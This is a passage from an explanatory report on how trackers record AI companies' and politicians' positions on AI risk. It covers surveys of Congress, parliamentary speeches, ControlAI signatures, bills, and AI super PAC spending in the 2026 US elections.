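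Anthropic's overall grade barely reflects the change. The company got a C+ in both the winter 2025 and summer editions, and its B- for Safety Frameworks was the best in that domain. An average can't show that a company has kept many good provisions but given up the most burdensome one. The panel still rewarded the framework's strengths, including detailed definitions of risk and outside reviews of the company's risk reports. However, one reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the institute's first recommendation to the company is to reverse it.

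Other trackers show why each entry needs a version number. SaferAI's 34% for Anthropic dates from December 2025, two months before the rewrite, and AI Lab Watch was last updated five months before it. An edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the frameworks of 12 companies and lists Anthropic's as version 2.2, so readers can see that the comparison doesn't cover version 3.0.

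A good entry would label the pause pledge "withdrawn" and quote the old and new wording side by side, with both dates and Anthropic's reason. Labeling it "broken" would require evidence that Anthropic failed to pause when the old policy required it, while that policy was still in force.

The entry should also link to the company's other statements about pausing. By July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, on condition that competitors in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify. Anthropic was unwilling to stop alone in both its statements and its policy that year, but a collection of quotations would show it moving towards a pause and a policy monitor would show it moving away from one.

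## Records of what politicians say about AI

Anyone who records a politician's position on AI has to piece it together from speeches, hearings, interviews and bills, and many politicians have said almost nothing about it. In 2026, two people each tried to cover every member of the US Congress. One found that views of AI largely follow party lines, while the other found no clear party split in who takes AGI seriously.

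### Two attempts to cover Congress

Zephaniah Roe published *What Washington Says About AGI* on 16 January 2026. Claude found statements by members of Congress, and GPT-4o used them to score each member on how seriously they took AGI, how concerned they were about existential risk, and how much competition with China drove their views. Roe plotted the scores against ideology ratings from GovTrack, a website that follows Congress.

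When a language model is asked for a number, it assigns a probability to each number it might write. Roe's program recorded the average of these numbers, weighted by probability, instead of a single answer. If GPT-4o gave a 60% chance to a score of 90 and a 40% chance to a score of 30, the program recorded 66. Averaging removes the randomness of sampling one answer, but a reader can't tell whether a 66 came from a split like this or from a model that would have answered 66 almost every time. Roe told a commenter that the scores were noisy but contained much more signal than noise.

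The wording of a scale can also make its scores ambiguous. On the China scale, a score of 0 meant either that a member thought relations with China were irrelevant to AI or that the member had never mentioned China.

Anusha Mathur coded members' positions by hand for a NOTUS survey published by early June. She usually labelled members critical if they had sponsored bills for more safeguards or voiced scepticism about AI, and positive if they had called for deregulation to speed it up. She labelled nearly 70% of the Republicans positive and nearly 60% of the Democrats critical. Less than 15% of Republicans were critical, and less than 15% of Democrats were positive. Her party breakdown of 134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and three independents adds up to 255, although she gives the total as 256. A discrepancy of one member would change either party's percentages by less than a point.

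| | *What Washington Says About AGI* | NOTUS |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 16 January 2026 | By early June 2026 |
| Main question | Does the member take AGI seriously? | Is the member critical of AI, positive or mixed? |
| Evidence | Public statements | Public statements and bills |
| Coder | GPT-4o, using Claude's research | One editor |
| Members without enough material | 151 | About 280 |
| Chance for members to reply | None reported | E-mail to every member |
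| Party split | No clear split on AGI | Wide |

### Why only one found a party split

The two studies differ mostly because they addressed different questions. Members can agree that AI will become extremely powerful and still disagree about whether the government should restrain it, and *What Washington Says About AGI* contains evidence of this. Roe estimated that about 20 members took AGI seriously and named 21: ten Democrats, ten Republicans and the independent senator Bernie Sanders. Roe noted beside each name whether the member also seemed concerned about safety.

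| Concerned about safety? | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 7 | 2 |
| Partly or possibly | 2 | 2 |
| No | 1 | 6 |

The parties are even on AGI but differ widely on safety, by seven members to two. With only ten members from each party, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about 7% of the time. Roe's wider results suggest the same difference, since most of the members with the highest scores for existential risk were Democrats, but Roe thought that chart looked mostly like noise.

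Most of the Republicans on the list spoke of AGI as a race with China. Mathur would probably have given a positive code to someone who wants America to build AGI first, and a critical code to a Democrat who expects equally powerful machines but wants safeguards. The findings of both studies could therefore be correct for the same people.

Mathur's use of bills probably widened the gap. One of her examples of a critical act was sponsoring the GUARDRAILS Act, which would protect state regulation by repealing a Trump executive order on national AI policy. *GUARDRAILS Act of 2026* (2026), from the American Institute of Physics' policy news service, lists 35 Democratic cosponsors and no Republicans. If she counted cosponsors as well as sponsors, that one bill could account for over 40% of the Democrats she coded as critical. But a Democrat might support it because they oppose Trump or believe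 in states' powers, without having a strong view of AI. Her example of a positive act, an article by Senator Mike Lee calling for easier building permits for AI infrastructure, has a similar weakness, because a politician can want easier permits for all kinds of construction.

The studies also covered different members. Nearly 70% of 118 Republicans and nearly 60% of 134 Democrats each come to about 80 people. Claude's search found something substantial on roughly 380 members, over a hundred more than Mathur could classify. Members who haven't spoken about AI may have weaker views than those who have, so neither set of results should be generalized to all of Congress.

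Committee assignments affect which members have spoken about AI. Zvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions* describes a House hearing on competition with China at which Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* and warned of a rogue AI army. Jill Tokuda and Nathaniel Moran also asked serious questions about advanced AI. All three are among Roe's 21. A member of the agriculture committee who shared their fears might have had no occasion to voice them.

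The classifications also depended on the coders' judgement. Roe lists Eric Burlison as taking AGI seriously, but in the quotation beside his name, Burlison only calls AI one of the century's most consequential technologies. Elissa Slotkin is listed as unconcerned about safety, even though she compares the questions AI raises to those raised by nuclear weapons in the quotation given. Mathur called her method "inherently subjective" and her categories loose.

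The five months between the studies probably mattered less than the difference in their questions, though the gap gave Mathur more bills to count. Roe released Claude's notes and quotations for every member in a single file, so a second coder could test this by applying Mathur's three labels to them. If the party split appeared, the difference in questions would explain most of the gap between the results. Otherwise, the bills and the choice of members would be more likely causes.

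### What members changed when they could reply

Mathur asked every member whether her label was right. Ten gave interviews and 38 more sent statements. Together they are less than a fifth of the members she classified, so most of the labels are still based only on her own reading.

The replies still had a large effect. About a dozen Democrats left the critical category and nearly 60% of the 134 Democrats remained in it, so the share before the replies must have been about 69%. On the public record alone, the parties looked about equally united, with close to 70% of Republicans positive and close to 70% of Democrats critical. After the replies, Democrats looked noticeably less united than Republicans.

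It is hard to tell whether this corrected Mathur's errors or recorded how members wanted to appear. Someone can warn of a revolution, as Dave Min did, without opposing the technology, so "mixed" may well describe him better than "critical". But he never disowned the warning, and his office had posted a news report containing it, *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), on his official website. He replied to Mathur with a new, more balanced statement and didn't point out any mistake in the quotation.

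The requests suggest that many offices were managing their image. Communications staff made the anxious calls and sent many of the e-mails and texts. Democrats mostly asked to look less hostile to AI, and the only Republican request came from a staffer who wanted a member moved from "mixed" to "very positive". Mathur concluded that some Democrats were uncomfortable seeming fully opposed to AI. She also quoted a Brookings Institution scholar who pointed to the industry's election spending.

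However, a faulty coding rule would produce much the same pattern. If coders treat every call for safeguards as criticism of AI, they will mislabel many Democrats who like the technology and want to regulate it, but very few Republicans. Even Sanders, who sponsored a bill to halt construction of new data centres, has said AI isn't inherently bad.

The content of a reply can help to separate the two explanations. An office may correct the record by pointing to an earlier speech or vote, or add to it by writing a new statement, as Min's did. A tracker should therefore keep the original label, the reply and the revised label, each with its own date. Readers can then use the original label for what a politician said unprompted and the revised label for the politician's considered position.

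### Slow and missing transcripts

Official transcripts record what politicians said before anyone asked them to approve a label for their position. In the US, the most useful transcripts come from committee hearings, where members question company heads and researchers. *C-QUERI* (Rudra, Magleby and Sikdar, 2025) turns the transcripts of 16,130 hearings into a searchable set of questions and answers. *CoCoHD* (Hiray, Liu and colleagues, 2024) contains records of 32,697 hearings from 1997 to January 2024.

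Neither collection is much use for following current views on AI. C-QUERI contains the transcripts available in April 2022, before ChatGPT came out. A newer edition would still lag, because the government publishes transcripts between two months and two years after a hearing. House terms last two years, so a voter might not be able to read what a representative said in a hearing until after the next election.

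Committees don't have to publish hearing transcripts, so some never appear. Hiray and colleagues found none for 2021 or 2022 from the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which had prioritized video over text during the pandemic. Recent hearings on AI have the same problem. The House Science Committee examined the administration's AI plan on 14 January 2026, two days before Roe's study came out. Legis1's *AI on Capitol Hill* cited statements from four members but noted that there was no public transcript.

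Trackers fill the gap with news reports, video and members' own websites. These are quicker, but someone chooses what each one includes. A member's office has little reason to post an embarrassing exchange, and a reporter at a two-hour meeting may use one sentence from each speaker.

Even with a published transcript, software must separate the speeches before it can assign each remark to a person. Rudra and colleagues checked 5,000 passages by hand and found that their software had divided 94% of them correctly. Most errors joined separate speeches, which could lead a tracker to attribute a witness's words to a member of Congress. The error rate was highest for the most recent Congress in the data, at about 15% (77 of 500 passages).

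Questions are also awkward evidence of what a politician believes. Rudra and colleagues point out that many questions in hearings are accusations or performances. At the meeting where Min spoke, the Arizona Republican Eli Crane asked the panel whether the AI race might mean "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". He may have been expressing a fear, or inviting the experts to dismiss it, as one of them did. A tracker should quote the question and label it as a question, because coding it as a warning would record a guess about Crane's motive as his position.

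### Speeches in 33 parliaments

Researchers get floor speeches much sooner than hearing transcripts. Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1,514,950 speech turns from 33 national parliaments for *Meeting the Coming Wave*, a study of how parties talk about AI's effects on work. The speeches run from January 2023 to April 2026, and the researchers finished collecting them that same April.

Chueri and Törnberg searched for words related to AI and automation in each parliament's languages and found 19,411 candidate speeches. They kept the search broad because they could discard irrelevant speeches later but couldn't recover any it had missed. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then selected 5,317 speeches that connected AI with work, about one in 285 of all the speeches in the collection. It labelled each by whether the speaker described AI as a threat, an opportunity or both, and by what the speaker wanted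 done.

Support for adoption and investment made up 55.2% of the proposed responses, regulation and restriction 21.8%, training 20.6% and compensation for workers 2.3%. Radical-left parties described AI as a threat in about nine out of ten speeches that took a clear view. Conservative, liberal, Christian democratic and radical-right parties described it as an opportunity in 80–86% of such speeches. Social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities about equally often.

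Chueri and Törnberg found that parties in government were more likely than opposition parties to present AI as an opportunity, even after allowing for ideology, country and year. In 2026 the Republicans held the presidency and both chambers of Congress, so part of the split that Mathur found in the NOTUS survey may come from who was in power. A survey of one country at one time can't separate the effect of being in power from what the parties believe. These results don't prove that taking office changes anyone's mind, but they are a reason to repeat the survey after power changes hands.

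The collection has little information on existential risk, because its "threat" label covers harm to workers, such as lost jobs and closer surveillance. The "regulation" label can also mislead anyone looking for support for AI safety laws, because the largest part of it, 36.1%, concerned copyright and protection for creative workers and the media.

Chueri and Törnberg also used only full sittings of lower houses, so that countries would be comparable. That excludes committee hearings and the US Senate, where Sanders, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal are three of the most outspoken members of Congress on AI. The data include 5,317 speeches across 936 parties, an average of fewer than six per party, so they can describe families of parties well but can't provide a position for most individual politicians.

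### How well language models code a stance

Chueri and Törnberg tested their model coder more thoroughly than Roe did. They compared Gemini's labels with those of the lead human coder on 538 speeches, and the two agreed 97.8% of the time on whether a speech was relevant. Some agreement is luck, so they also reported Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when coders agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree:

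kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.947 for this test. A second person then coded 190 speeches chosen to be difficult, and agreement with Gemini fell to 85.8%. Chance would have produced about 55.8%, so kappa was 0.68. Labels were also scored on F1, which penalises both wrong and missed labels and has a maximum of 1. The labels for threat and opportunity scored 0.89 in both tests, while those for proposed responses fell from 0.88 to 0.83.

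This is strong evidence that a good model can sort a speech into a few well-defined categories. Scoring a politician is harder. In Chueri and Törnberg's test, Gemini received the complete speech and its instructions, but not the speaker's party. Claude had to find the statements on the web, choose which ones mattered and write notes on them, and the test doesn't cover any of those steps. Claude also knew whose record it was searching, so the politician's reputation could easily have influenced its judgment.

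Unclear statements are another difficulty. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared two model judges with a human who had scored chatbots' answers about abortion from 0 to 10. The models came within about a point of the human on average, but only on the 145 answers that both models scored. Both classed 527 of the 700 answers as refusals, and they disagreed on how to class the other 28. The author had already removed 33 answers, mostly because the human coding was missing, inconsistent or doubtful. The close agreement therefore covers only the clearest fifth of the answers. Politicians avoid clear answers at least as often as chatbots do, so a test of model judges on politicians' statements should include evasive ones.

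One of Roe's readers suggested having separate copies of the model check the work, and Roe agreed that it would help. Those checks would catch occasional slips, but *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026), which used models to code countries' political development, warns that models trained on similar texts can agree because they share a bias. It recommends using models for a cheap first pass and people for the disputed cases.

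Labeling errors that hardly affect a chart of the parties can make a page about one politician wrong. Suppose 60 of 100 senators are critical of AI, and a coder mislabels one in ten of the critical senators and one in ten of the others. The coder will count 54 + 4 = 58 critical senators, which is close to 60. But ten senators will have the wrong label, and a voter who looks up one of them will be misinformed.

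OpenPolicyAI's *All Politicians* is an example of an unchecked list. In May 2026 it scored 100 senators for "AI governance alignment", with a confidence figure for each, but gave no method beside the scores. Thirty-four senators had exactly 80%, including Sanders and the Alabama Republican Tommy Tuberville, whose politics differ widely. Eight others had 30% with 26% confidence. One of them was Ted Cruz, who almost certainly had a record on AI, since his committee oversees the Commerce Department, where the government's AI safety researchers work. Most likely, the software filled in a standard number when its search failed, which is less informative than leaving the entry empty.

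### After September 2026

Both surveys of Congress came before a burst of statements in September that followed Jacob Coxon's public break with Anthropic. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules* (2026) reported that some of these statements came from lawmakers who seldom took a forceful part in debates about AI. Democrats led the calls for new rules, joined by a smaller number of Republicans. Cruz spoke on television about legislation on "catastrophic risks" and said he was working on a bill with the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

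The party leaders in the House still disagreed about what to do. WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) quotes the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, calling AI "serious" but leaving it to companies to slow down if they wish. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, demanded immediate action by Congress. A tracker that recorded only whether politicians took the dangers seriously could put the two men in the same category, despite their opposing positions on regulation.

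Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, described Hawley, a Republican, and Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressing for a vote on their AI bill. Both men were already on Roe's January list as concerned about safety, so their alliance isn't evidence that either had changed his mind. It is also compatible with a wide gap between the average Republican and the average Democrat. Measuring a shift would require counting members who said something in September that they had not said before.

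A new tracker, airiskrecord.org, makes that possible. It grades members of the next Congress and records their positions on four safety topics. Amram (2026) announced it on 19 November 2026 in *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* By his count, 42 senators and 120 House members have earned an A or a B, meaning they have made statements taking catastrophic risk seriously. He plans to update the tracker weekly, a commitment that neither earlier survey included.

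Roe's list contained seven senators and 14 House members, so the total appears to have grown nearly eightfold in ten months. September's events must explain some of the increase. But Roe listed people who took AGI seriously, while Amram grades concern about catastrophe, and a senator can worry about engineered pandemics without expecting AGI. Amram's tracker also covers newly elected members. And because it counts anyone who has ever made such a statement, the total doesn't fall when a sitting member becomes less concerned.

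Amram had Claude grade everyone, then checked nearly all the senators, making a few changes. He checked the House less thoroughly, so the Senate figure is more reliable. Part of the difference between the chambers, 42% of senators against 28% of representatives, may come from this uneven checking or from senators' greater press coverage. It would help to know how many of Claude's grades he changed, and whether he read the evidence before seeing the grade, since a checker who sees a plausible grade first will probably leave it unchanged.

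The separate fields for safety topics are clearly better than a single label because they can show that a member fears catastrophe but opposes a particular remedy. Amram gives Senator Chris Van Hollen an A for remarks such as "Frontier AI models pose risks for all of humanity today", and gives Chuck Schumer a B. Neither grade shows how the senator would vote on a licensing bill, so the topic fields are a better place to start for that question.

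### Britain

British trackers can use well-organised parliamentary records, but these contain more speeches than votes on AI safety. Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety* (2025) gathers what one MP, Luke Charters, said in a debate on 10 December 2025 and links to the full text in Hansard, the official record. The site lets readers easily see everything an MP said, rather than a journalist's selection. The debate took place in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber, where MPs can't vote on the subject they are discussing, so the record doesn't show which measures they would support.

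Once politicians vote on AI, trackers will have to decide which votes count. mySociety, the charity behind the website TheyWorkForYou, groups related votes into policies and labels each vote "scoring" or "informative". Only scoring votes affect the headline on whether an MP is for or against a policy. The site also compares MPs with party colleagues who took part in the same votes, which helps readers notice MPs who rebel. This comparison would be useful for votes on AI, since a vote with the party may reflect party discipline more than the MP's own beliefs.

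The AI Safety Voter Alliance's *Founding Statement* describes a planned scorecard that will grade British candidates from A to F. The scorecard will use one set of criteria until Parliament starts voting on AI safety laws, then another that includes votes. Its best feature is that candidates about whom there is too little information will get a question mark rather than a failing grade.

The grades will measure how far candidates agree with the alliance's principles, which include licences for frontier AI and limits on computing power. A candidate who fears extinction from AI but prefers a different remedy could therefore get a low grade. The alliance also asks voters to pledge to follow its recommendations or give them substantial weight, which makes the scorecard a campaigning tool. Readers will need the promised list of sources to separate what a candidate said from the alliance's opinion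 of it.

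## Signatures, questionnaires, bills and campaign money

When a politician signs a statement, answers a questionnaire or votes on a bill, the wording is fixed and anyone can read it, so classifying the politician's position takes much less guesswork than it does with a speech. But somebody else usually chose the wording, and the politician may have accepted it for reasons that have little to do with AI. Campaign money is even weaker evidence, because it shows what donors hope a politician will do.

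### One campaign and three statements

ControlAI collects legislators' signatures as well as quotations. By 5 May 2026, 125 British parliamentarians had signed its statement, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, according to an EA Forum assessment by lgonza and a co-author. The campaign had started with no parliamentary contacts in December 2024 and took more than 160 meetings to get that far. Both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded, and ControlAI commented on their draft. They disclose the conflict of interest, but their totals are best treated as close to the campaign's own.

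Outsiders can check the total because the names are public. In May, the British version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* listed 120 different people, one of them twice. It included all 32 devolved members but only 88 from Westminster, so the page was probably a little behind the campaign's count. News reports can lag too. On 30 July, Ahmed (2026) still put the number at "more than 125" in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*.

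The share of parliamentarians who have signed is less certain. The EA Forum assessment gives about 8.9%, which implies a total of about 1,400 parliamentarians, roughly the size of the two Houses at Westminster without the devolved legislatures. The 93 Westminster signatories are about 6.6% of that total.

ControlAI also asks legislators in other countries to sign a statement, but with different text. Its *Campaign Statement* for Canada contains a stronger demand, and the English version of its *Campaign Statement* for Germany is nearly identical to the Canadian one.

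| | Britain | Canada | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| On extinction | Scientists and company heads have said that reducing the risk should be a global priority | Scientists and company heads have warned of "an extinction risk on par with nuclear war" | Same as Canada |
| On superintelligence | It "would compromise national and global security" | It can compromise national security and "escape human oversight" | Same as Canada |
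| What the government should do | Introduce "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems" | Negotiate an international regime to "prohibit the development of superintelligent AI" | Same as Canada |
| Entries on the page | 120, without the duplicate | 13 | 1 |

Adding 125, 13 and 1 gives 139 legislators, but not all of them have called for a ban on superintelligence. The British signatories asked only for regulation, and an MP could sign that text while opposing a ban. Strictly speaking, they haven't even said that AI could cause extinction, only that prominent people have called the risk a priority. The Canadian text goes further than the 2023 expert statement it echoes, which ranked reducing the risk alongside preventing nuclear war as a priority but didn't describe the two dangers as equally great.

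The Canadian list is hard to count even on its own. Martin Champoux signed "on behalf of the MPs of Bloc Québécois", so one of the 13 entries represents a whole parliamentary party, and the page doesn't show whether each member agreed. The German text has an obvious copying error, since it proposes to protect Germans through an agreement that "Canada should negotiate". The one German signatory, Matthias David Mieves, may well have read a correct version in his own language. A tracker should find out which text he signed before presenting it as his view.

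A name's absence from the British list means very little. Even if each of the roughly 160 meetings had been with a different member of the two Houses, almost nine in ten members would not have had one. Not signing after a meeting is more informative, but the list doesn't separate members who met ControlAI and didn't sign from those whom nobody approached. ControlAI won over about 48.5% of the politicians who were not already supporters when they met its staff. Some of the others must have disagreed, while some may have wanted different wording or held a government post that made it awkward to call for new laws. ControlAI could publish the names of those who declined, but it has good reason not to embarrass people it still hopes to persuade.

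### What candidates were asked

The *Campaign AI Scorecard*, an early American effort to record candidates' positions on AI, used campaign websites rather than answers from the candidates. Staff at the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, read the websites in late August 2024 and published the results as red, yellow and green lights. They covered the presidential and vice-presidential candidates, along with Senate races in battleground states and for open seats.

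A red light meant that the candidate's website had no clear statement on AI policy. The Center didn't judge the positions, so a candidate who promised to abolish every rule on AI could avoid a red light, while a candidate who feared AI but hadn't mentioned it online would get one. The scorecard measured whether campaigns thought AI was worth mentioning to voters, which was useful to know in 2024. But most people read a red light as a bad mark, so the Center's choice of colours was misleading.

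Early in 2026, Public First Action, a non-profit that wants stronger AI safeguards, prepared a questionnaire for candidates for the House, the Senate, governor and state attorney general. According to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate*, it covered transparency, protecting children, effects on workers, national security, whistleblowers and the division of power between federal and state governments. Axios mentioned no plan to publish the answers. Voters can't use unpublished answers, and a candidate can abandon them later with little consequence.

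The group is also tied to organisations that pay for election advertising, so candidates had a strong incentive to give it the answers it wanted. Their replies would be better evidence of what they were willing to tell a possible backer than of what they believed.

The Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against harmful technology design, has a guide to the 2026 midterms that suggests five questions for voters to ask candidates, with sample green, yellow and red replies to each. The guide contains no answers from real candidates and refers readers to another website, ontheballot.ai, for those. The questions cover communities' say over AI's local effects, the lack of regulation, job losses, companies' accountability for harm, and children's use of chatbots, but not extinction or loss of control.

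The guide's colours do reflect approval. A red reply dismisses the problems and may be "catering to AI industry narratives", so a candidate with careful arguments against new rules would probably get red. Voters also assign the colours themselves, so two people at the same town-hall meeting could rate the same answer differently.

### Finding the bills

Elected politicians leave a more formal record in the bills they sponsor, but a tracker has to find those bills. Will Rinehart, a scholar at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, built AI Policy Hub to do this, as he describes in *Introducing My New AI Tracking Site* (Rinehart, 2026). Every Monday morning, a program searches LegiScan, a database of state and federal legislation, for bills that contain any of eight terms, from broad ones such as "algorithm" to narrow ones such as "deepfake" and "facial recognition". The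 program saves the results as data files, and the site rebuilds automatically. State bills appear on a map, and federal bills appear in a table that shows each one's status, last action, committee and sponsors.

A keyword search both overcounts and undercounts AI bills. The term "algorithm" may bring in a bill about software that sets rents, and a huge budget bill that mentions AI once counts as much as a bill devoted to AI. A bill to limit exports of advanced chips may contain none of the eight terms. The Center for Humane Technology says well over 1,000 bills have been introduced in the states, but any total depends heavily on the search terms.

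When Rinehart announced the site in April 2026, users could filter federal bills by committee. Congress assigns bills to committees, so Rinehart doesn't have to classify them himself, but the committee doesn't show whether a bill would tighten or loosen the rules. He planned to have Claude analyse the bills next. That could produce more useful categories, but he would need to check a sample by hand, as Chueri and Törnberg did with speeches. He also listed court cases and current laws among the site's gaps.

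### What sponsorship and votes add

Sponsoring a bill commits a politician to a remedy, which a speech about the dangers of AI doesn't do. On 18 March 2026, the British MP Alex Sobel and colleagues tabled an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI models in an emergency. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it, including John McDonnell and Sir Desmond Swayne, who had both signed ControlAI's statement.

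Roughly 45 MPs had signed that statement by May, which means that far more were willing to support regulation in general than to put their names to this power. The gap may overstate their reluctance, because some probably signed after March and others may never have seen the amendment. Sponsorship also commits an MP to fairly little, since many proposals never come to a vote. The Commons had not considered this amendment when lgonza and the co-author wrote about it.

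A legislator's vote may be a poor guide to their views, even though it forces them to choose. In 2025 the US Senate voted to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, the Republican Thom Tillis was the only senator who did not vote for removal. Bernie Sanders and Ted Cruz therefore voted the same way, although they disagree widely about regulation. A tracker that labelled senators by this vote would give almost all of them the same label, so closer votes are more informative.

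### Following the money

Most of the AI money in US federal elections goes through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on advertising if they act independently of candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two networks of super PACs on opposite sides of the dispute over regulation. Leading the Future wants light rules and a single federal law that overrides state ones. Its main donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Each network has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans.

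AI Money Watch, which the progressive group Demand Progress launched in June 2026, tracks only Leading the Future. Common Dreams reported that at launch the site covered 21 races and showed $5.7 million of advertising against Alex Bores. Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote his state's AI safety law, was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. The site did not show that Public First was spending heavily to support him.

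AI Vote Guide covers both sides. *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending* describes it as a site for ordinary voters, with seven networks, 25 federal candidates and five states where Meta and others were spending on legislative races. The state coverage matters because both trackers rely mainly on Federal Election Commission (FEC) records, which include only spending for and against federal candidates. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that a PAC backed by Meta had spent more than $1.2 million at state level in Texas.

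*About This Tracker*, from the AI news publication Transformer, explains how to turn Federal Election Commission filings into a database. A program collects new filings every six hours. Rapid reports show who paid for advertising for or against a candidate, while longer periodic reports list donors and transfers between committees. When a committee amends a filing, the new version replaces the old one.

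Advertising therefore appears quickly. On 12 June, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, another tracker, recorded a $418,000 purchase in support of Bores dated 10 June. But campaigns spend a great deal in their last days. About ten days before the primary on 23 June, that tracker had counted $12.5 million from the two networks for and against Bores. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an analysis of FEC records for The Intercept, put the final total at $21.3 million or more, so a voter who checked the tracker about ten days before the primary would have seen less than 60% of the spending.

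Information about donors can arrive too late for voters to use. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reported from second-quarter filings that one of Public First's super PACs had raised about $3.4 million, much of it from Anthropic's executives and employees. Nearly all of that money had gone to the committee supporting Bores, who had lost by the time Axios reported the donations.

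Campaign finance filings don't show whose money paid for much of the advertising. Public First Action is a type of non-profit that doesn't have to name its donors, and *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) found that it had passed $24.3 million to its three super PACs. Sledge reported that Anthropic has given the non-profit $40 million on condition that the money not go to elections. A restricted gift can still help a campaign indirectly by freeing other funds.

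Leading the Future must name its donors, but it has made its spending harder to follow. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites an analysis by Sledge, which found that the super PAC had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks the disclosure rules.

A tracker can also double-count money that moves within a network. Leading the Future had disbursed about $52 million by the time Koltai wrote, but $40 million of that went to its own Democratic and Republican arms. Adding the parent's disbursements to the arms' advertising spending would count the transferred money again when the arms spent it.

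Published totals also differ because some include unspent money. AI Vote Guide's maker wrote in the spring that AI companies and investors had put roughly $185 million into the midterms. In June, Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) put spending on congressional races at $43.3 million, citing the research group OpenSecrets. The larger figure probably includes money raised or promised but not yet spent, as well as spending in the states.

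### A donor's bet on a candidate

Super PACs buy their own advertising, and candidates have no legal say in it, so Common Dreams was misleading when it described AI Money Watch as a way to see which candidates were "on the take". The spending shows what donors expect from a candidate, though donors can be wrong.

A tracker that inferred politicians' views on AI from campaign money would have got Byron Donalds and Ben McAdams wrong. The Leading the Future network spent over $2 million on advertising for Donalds, the Republican who won the race for governor of Florida. He then backed state AI regulations that the network's funders opposed, as NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reported. McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails and said that AI "could also destroy our kids".

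Support from Public First is also ambiguous. Its Republican arm ran advertisements for Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, who wants to restrict foreign adversaries' access to AI chips. A senator can hold that view because of competition with China, without worrying about AI escaping human control.

The advertisements are little help in tracking politicians' positions on AI. Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the advertisements often don't mention AI. Leading the Future funded one that praised McAdams because he "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior".

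Company names on donations can mislead as well. Transformer groups individual donors by employer, which helps reveal patterns. But Brockman helped to fund Leading the Future, while employees of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together gave more than $2 million to Public First's side. A donation labelled "OpenAI" could support either side, so it isn't reliable evidence of the company's position.

### After the November elections

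The writer Molly White's tracker, Tech Influence Watch, had recorded $79 million of AI super PAC spending across 68 congressional seats by election day, 3 November. White (2026) calculated in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* that $50.2 million of it was meant to benefit Democrats and $28.8 million Republicans. NDTV Profit reported higher totals for the two main networks, perhaps because its figures include state races and other activities.

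| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules that override state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Reported spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's record looks much better, but it spread its money widely and backed many candidates in safe seats, which can greatly raise a success rate. For example, a spokesman for the cryptocurrency network Fairshake claimed wins in about 92% of its races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

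Win counts also leave out how much a group spent on each race. An article on Rep. Ted Lieu's office website reported that Public First had won ten of the 11 primaries it entered, losing only Bores's. But it spent about $15 million on Bores, far more than on any of its other candidates whose totals White or NDTV Profit reported.

White's own tracker, *Election results*, avoids some of these problems by separating competitive races from safe ones and scoring primary spending separately. The morning after the election, White (2026) reported in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that the side backed by crypto and AI money had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by then. AI groups had spent money in nine of the 12. The candidates they favoured lost six of those races and won two, and in the ninth, AI groups had spent on opposing sides.

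These losses are weak evidence that voters were punishing candidates for their AI backers. Most of the losing candidates were Republicans in a year when Democrats did well across the country. Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, lost despite more than $4 million from groups linked to Leading the Future, but *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) also describes national conditions as strongly unfavorable to her party. The two networks had mostly stopped directly supporting candidates in general elections by then, so there are few races from which to judge their influence.

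The Bores primary is a better test of how to score campaign spending, because both networks spent heavily on it. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and he lost. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the network defeated a legislator whose law it disliked but didn't necessarily gain an ally. A tracker that treated all AI money as one industry's would record about $15 million on the losing side and $8.1 million on the winning side, which would look like a defeat for the industry even though the network opposed to strict regulation had achieved its immediate goal.

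## Keeping the records accurate

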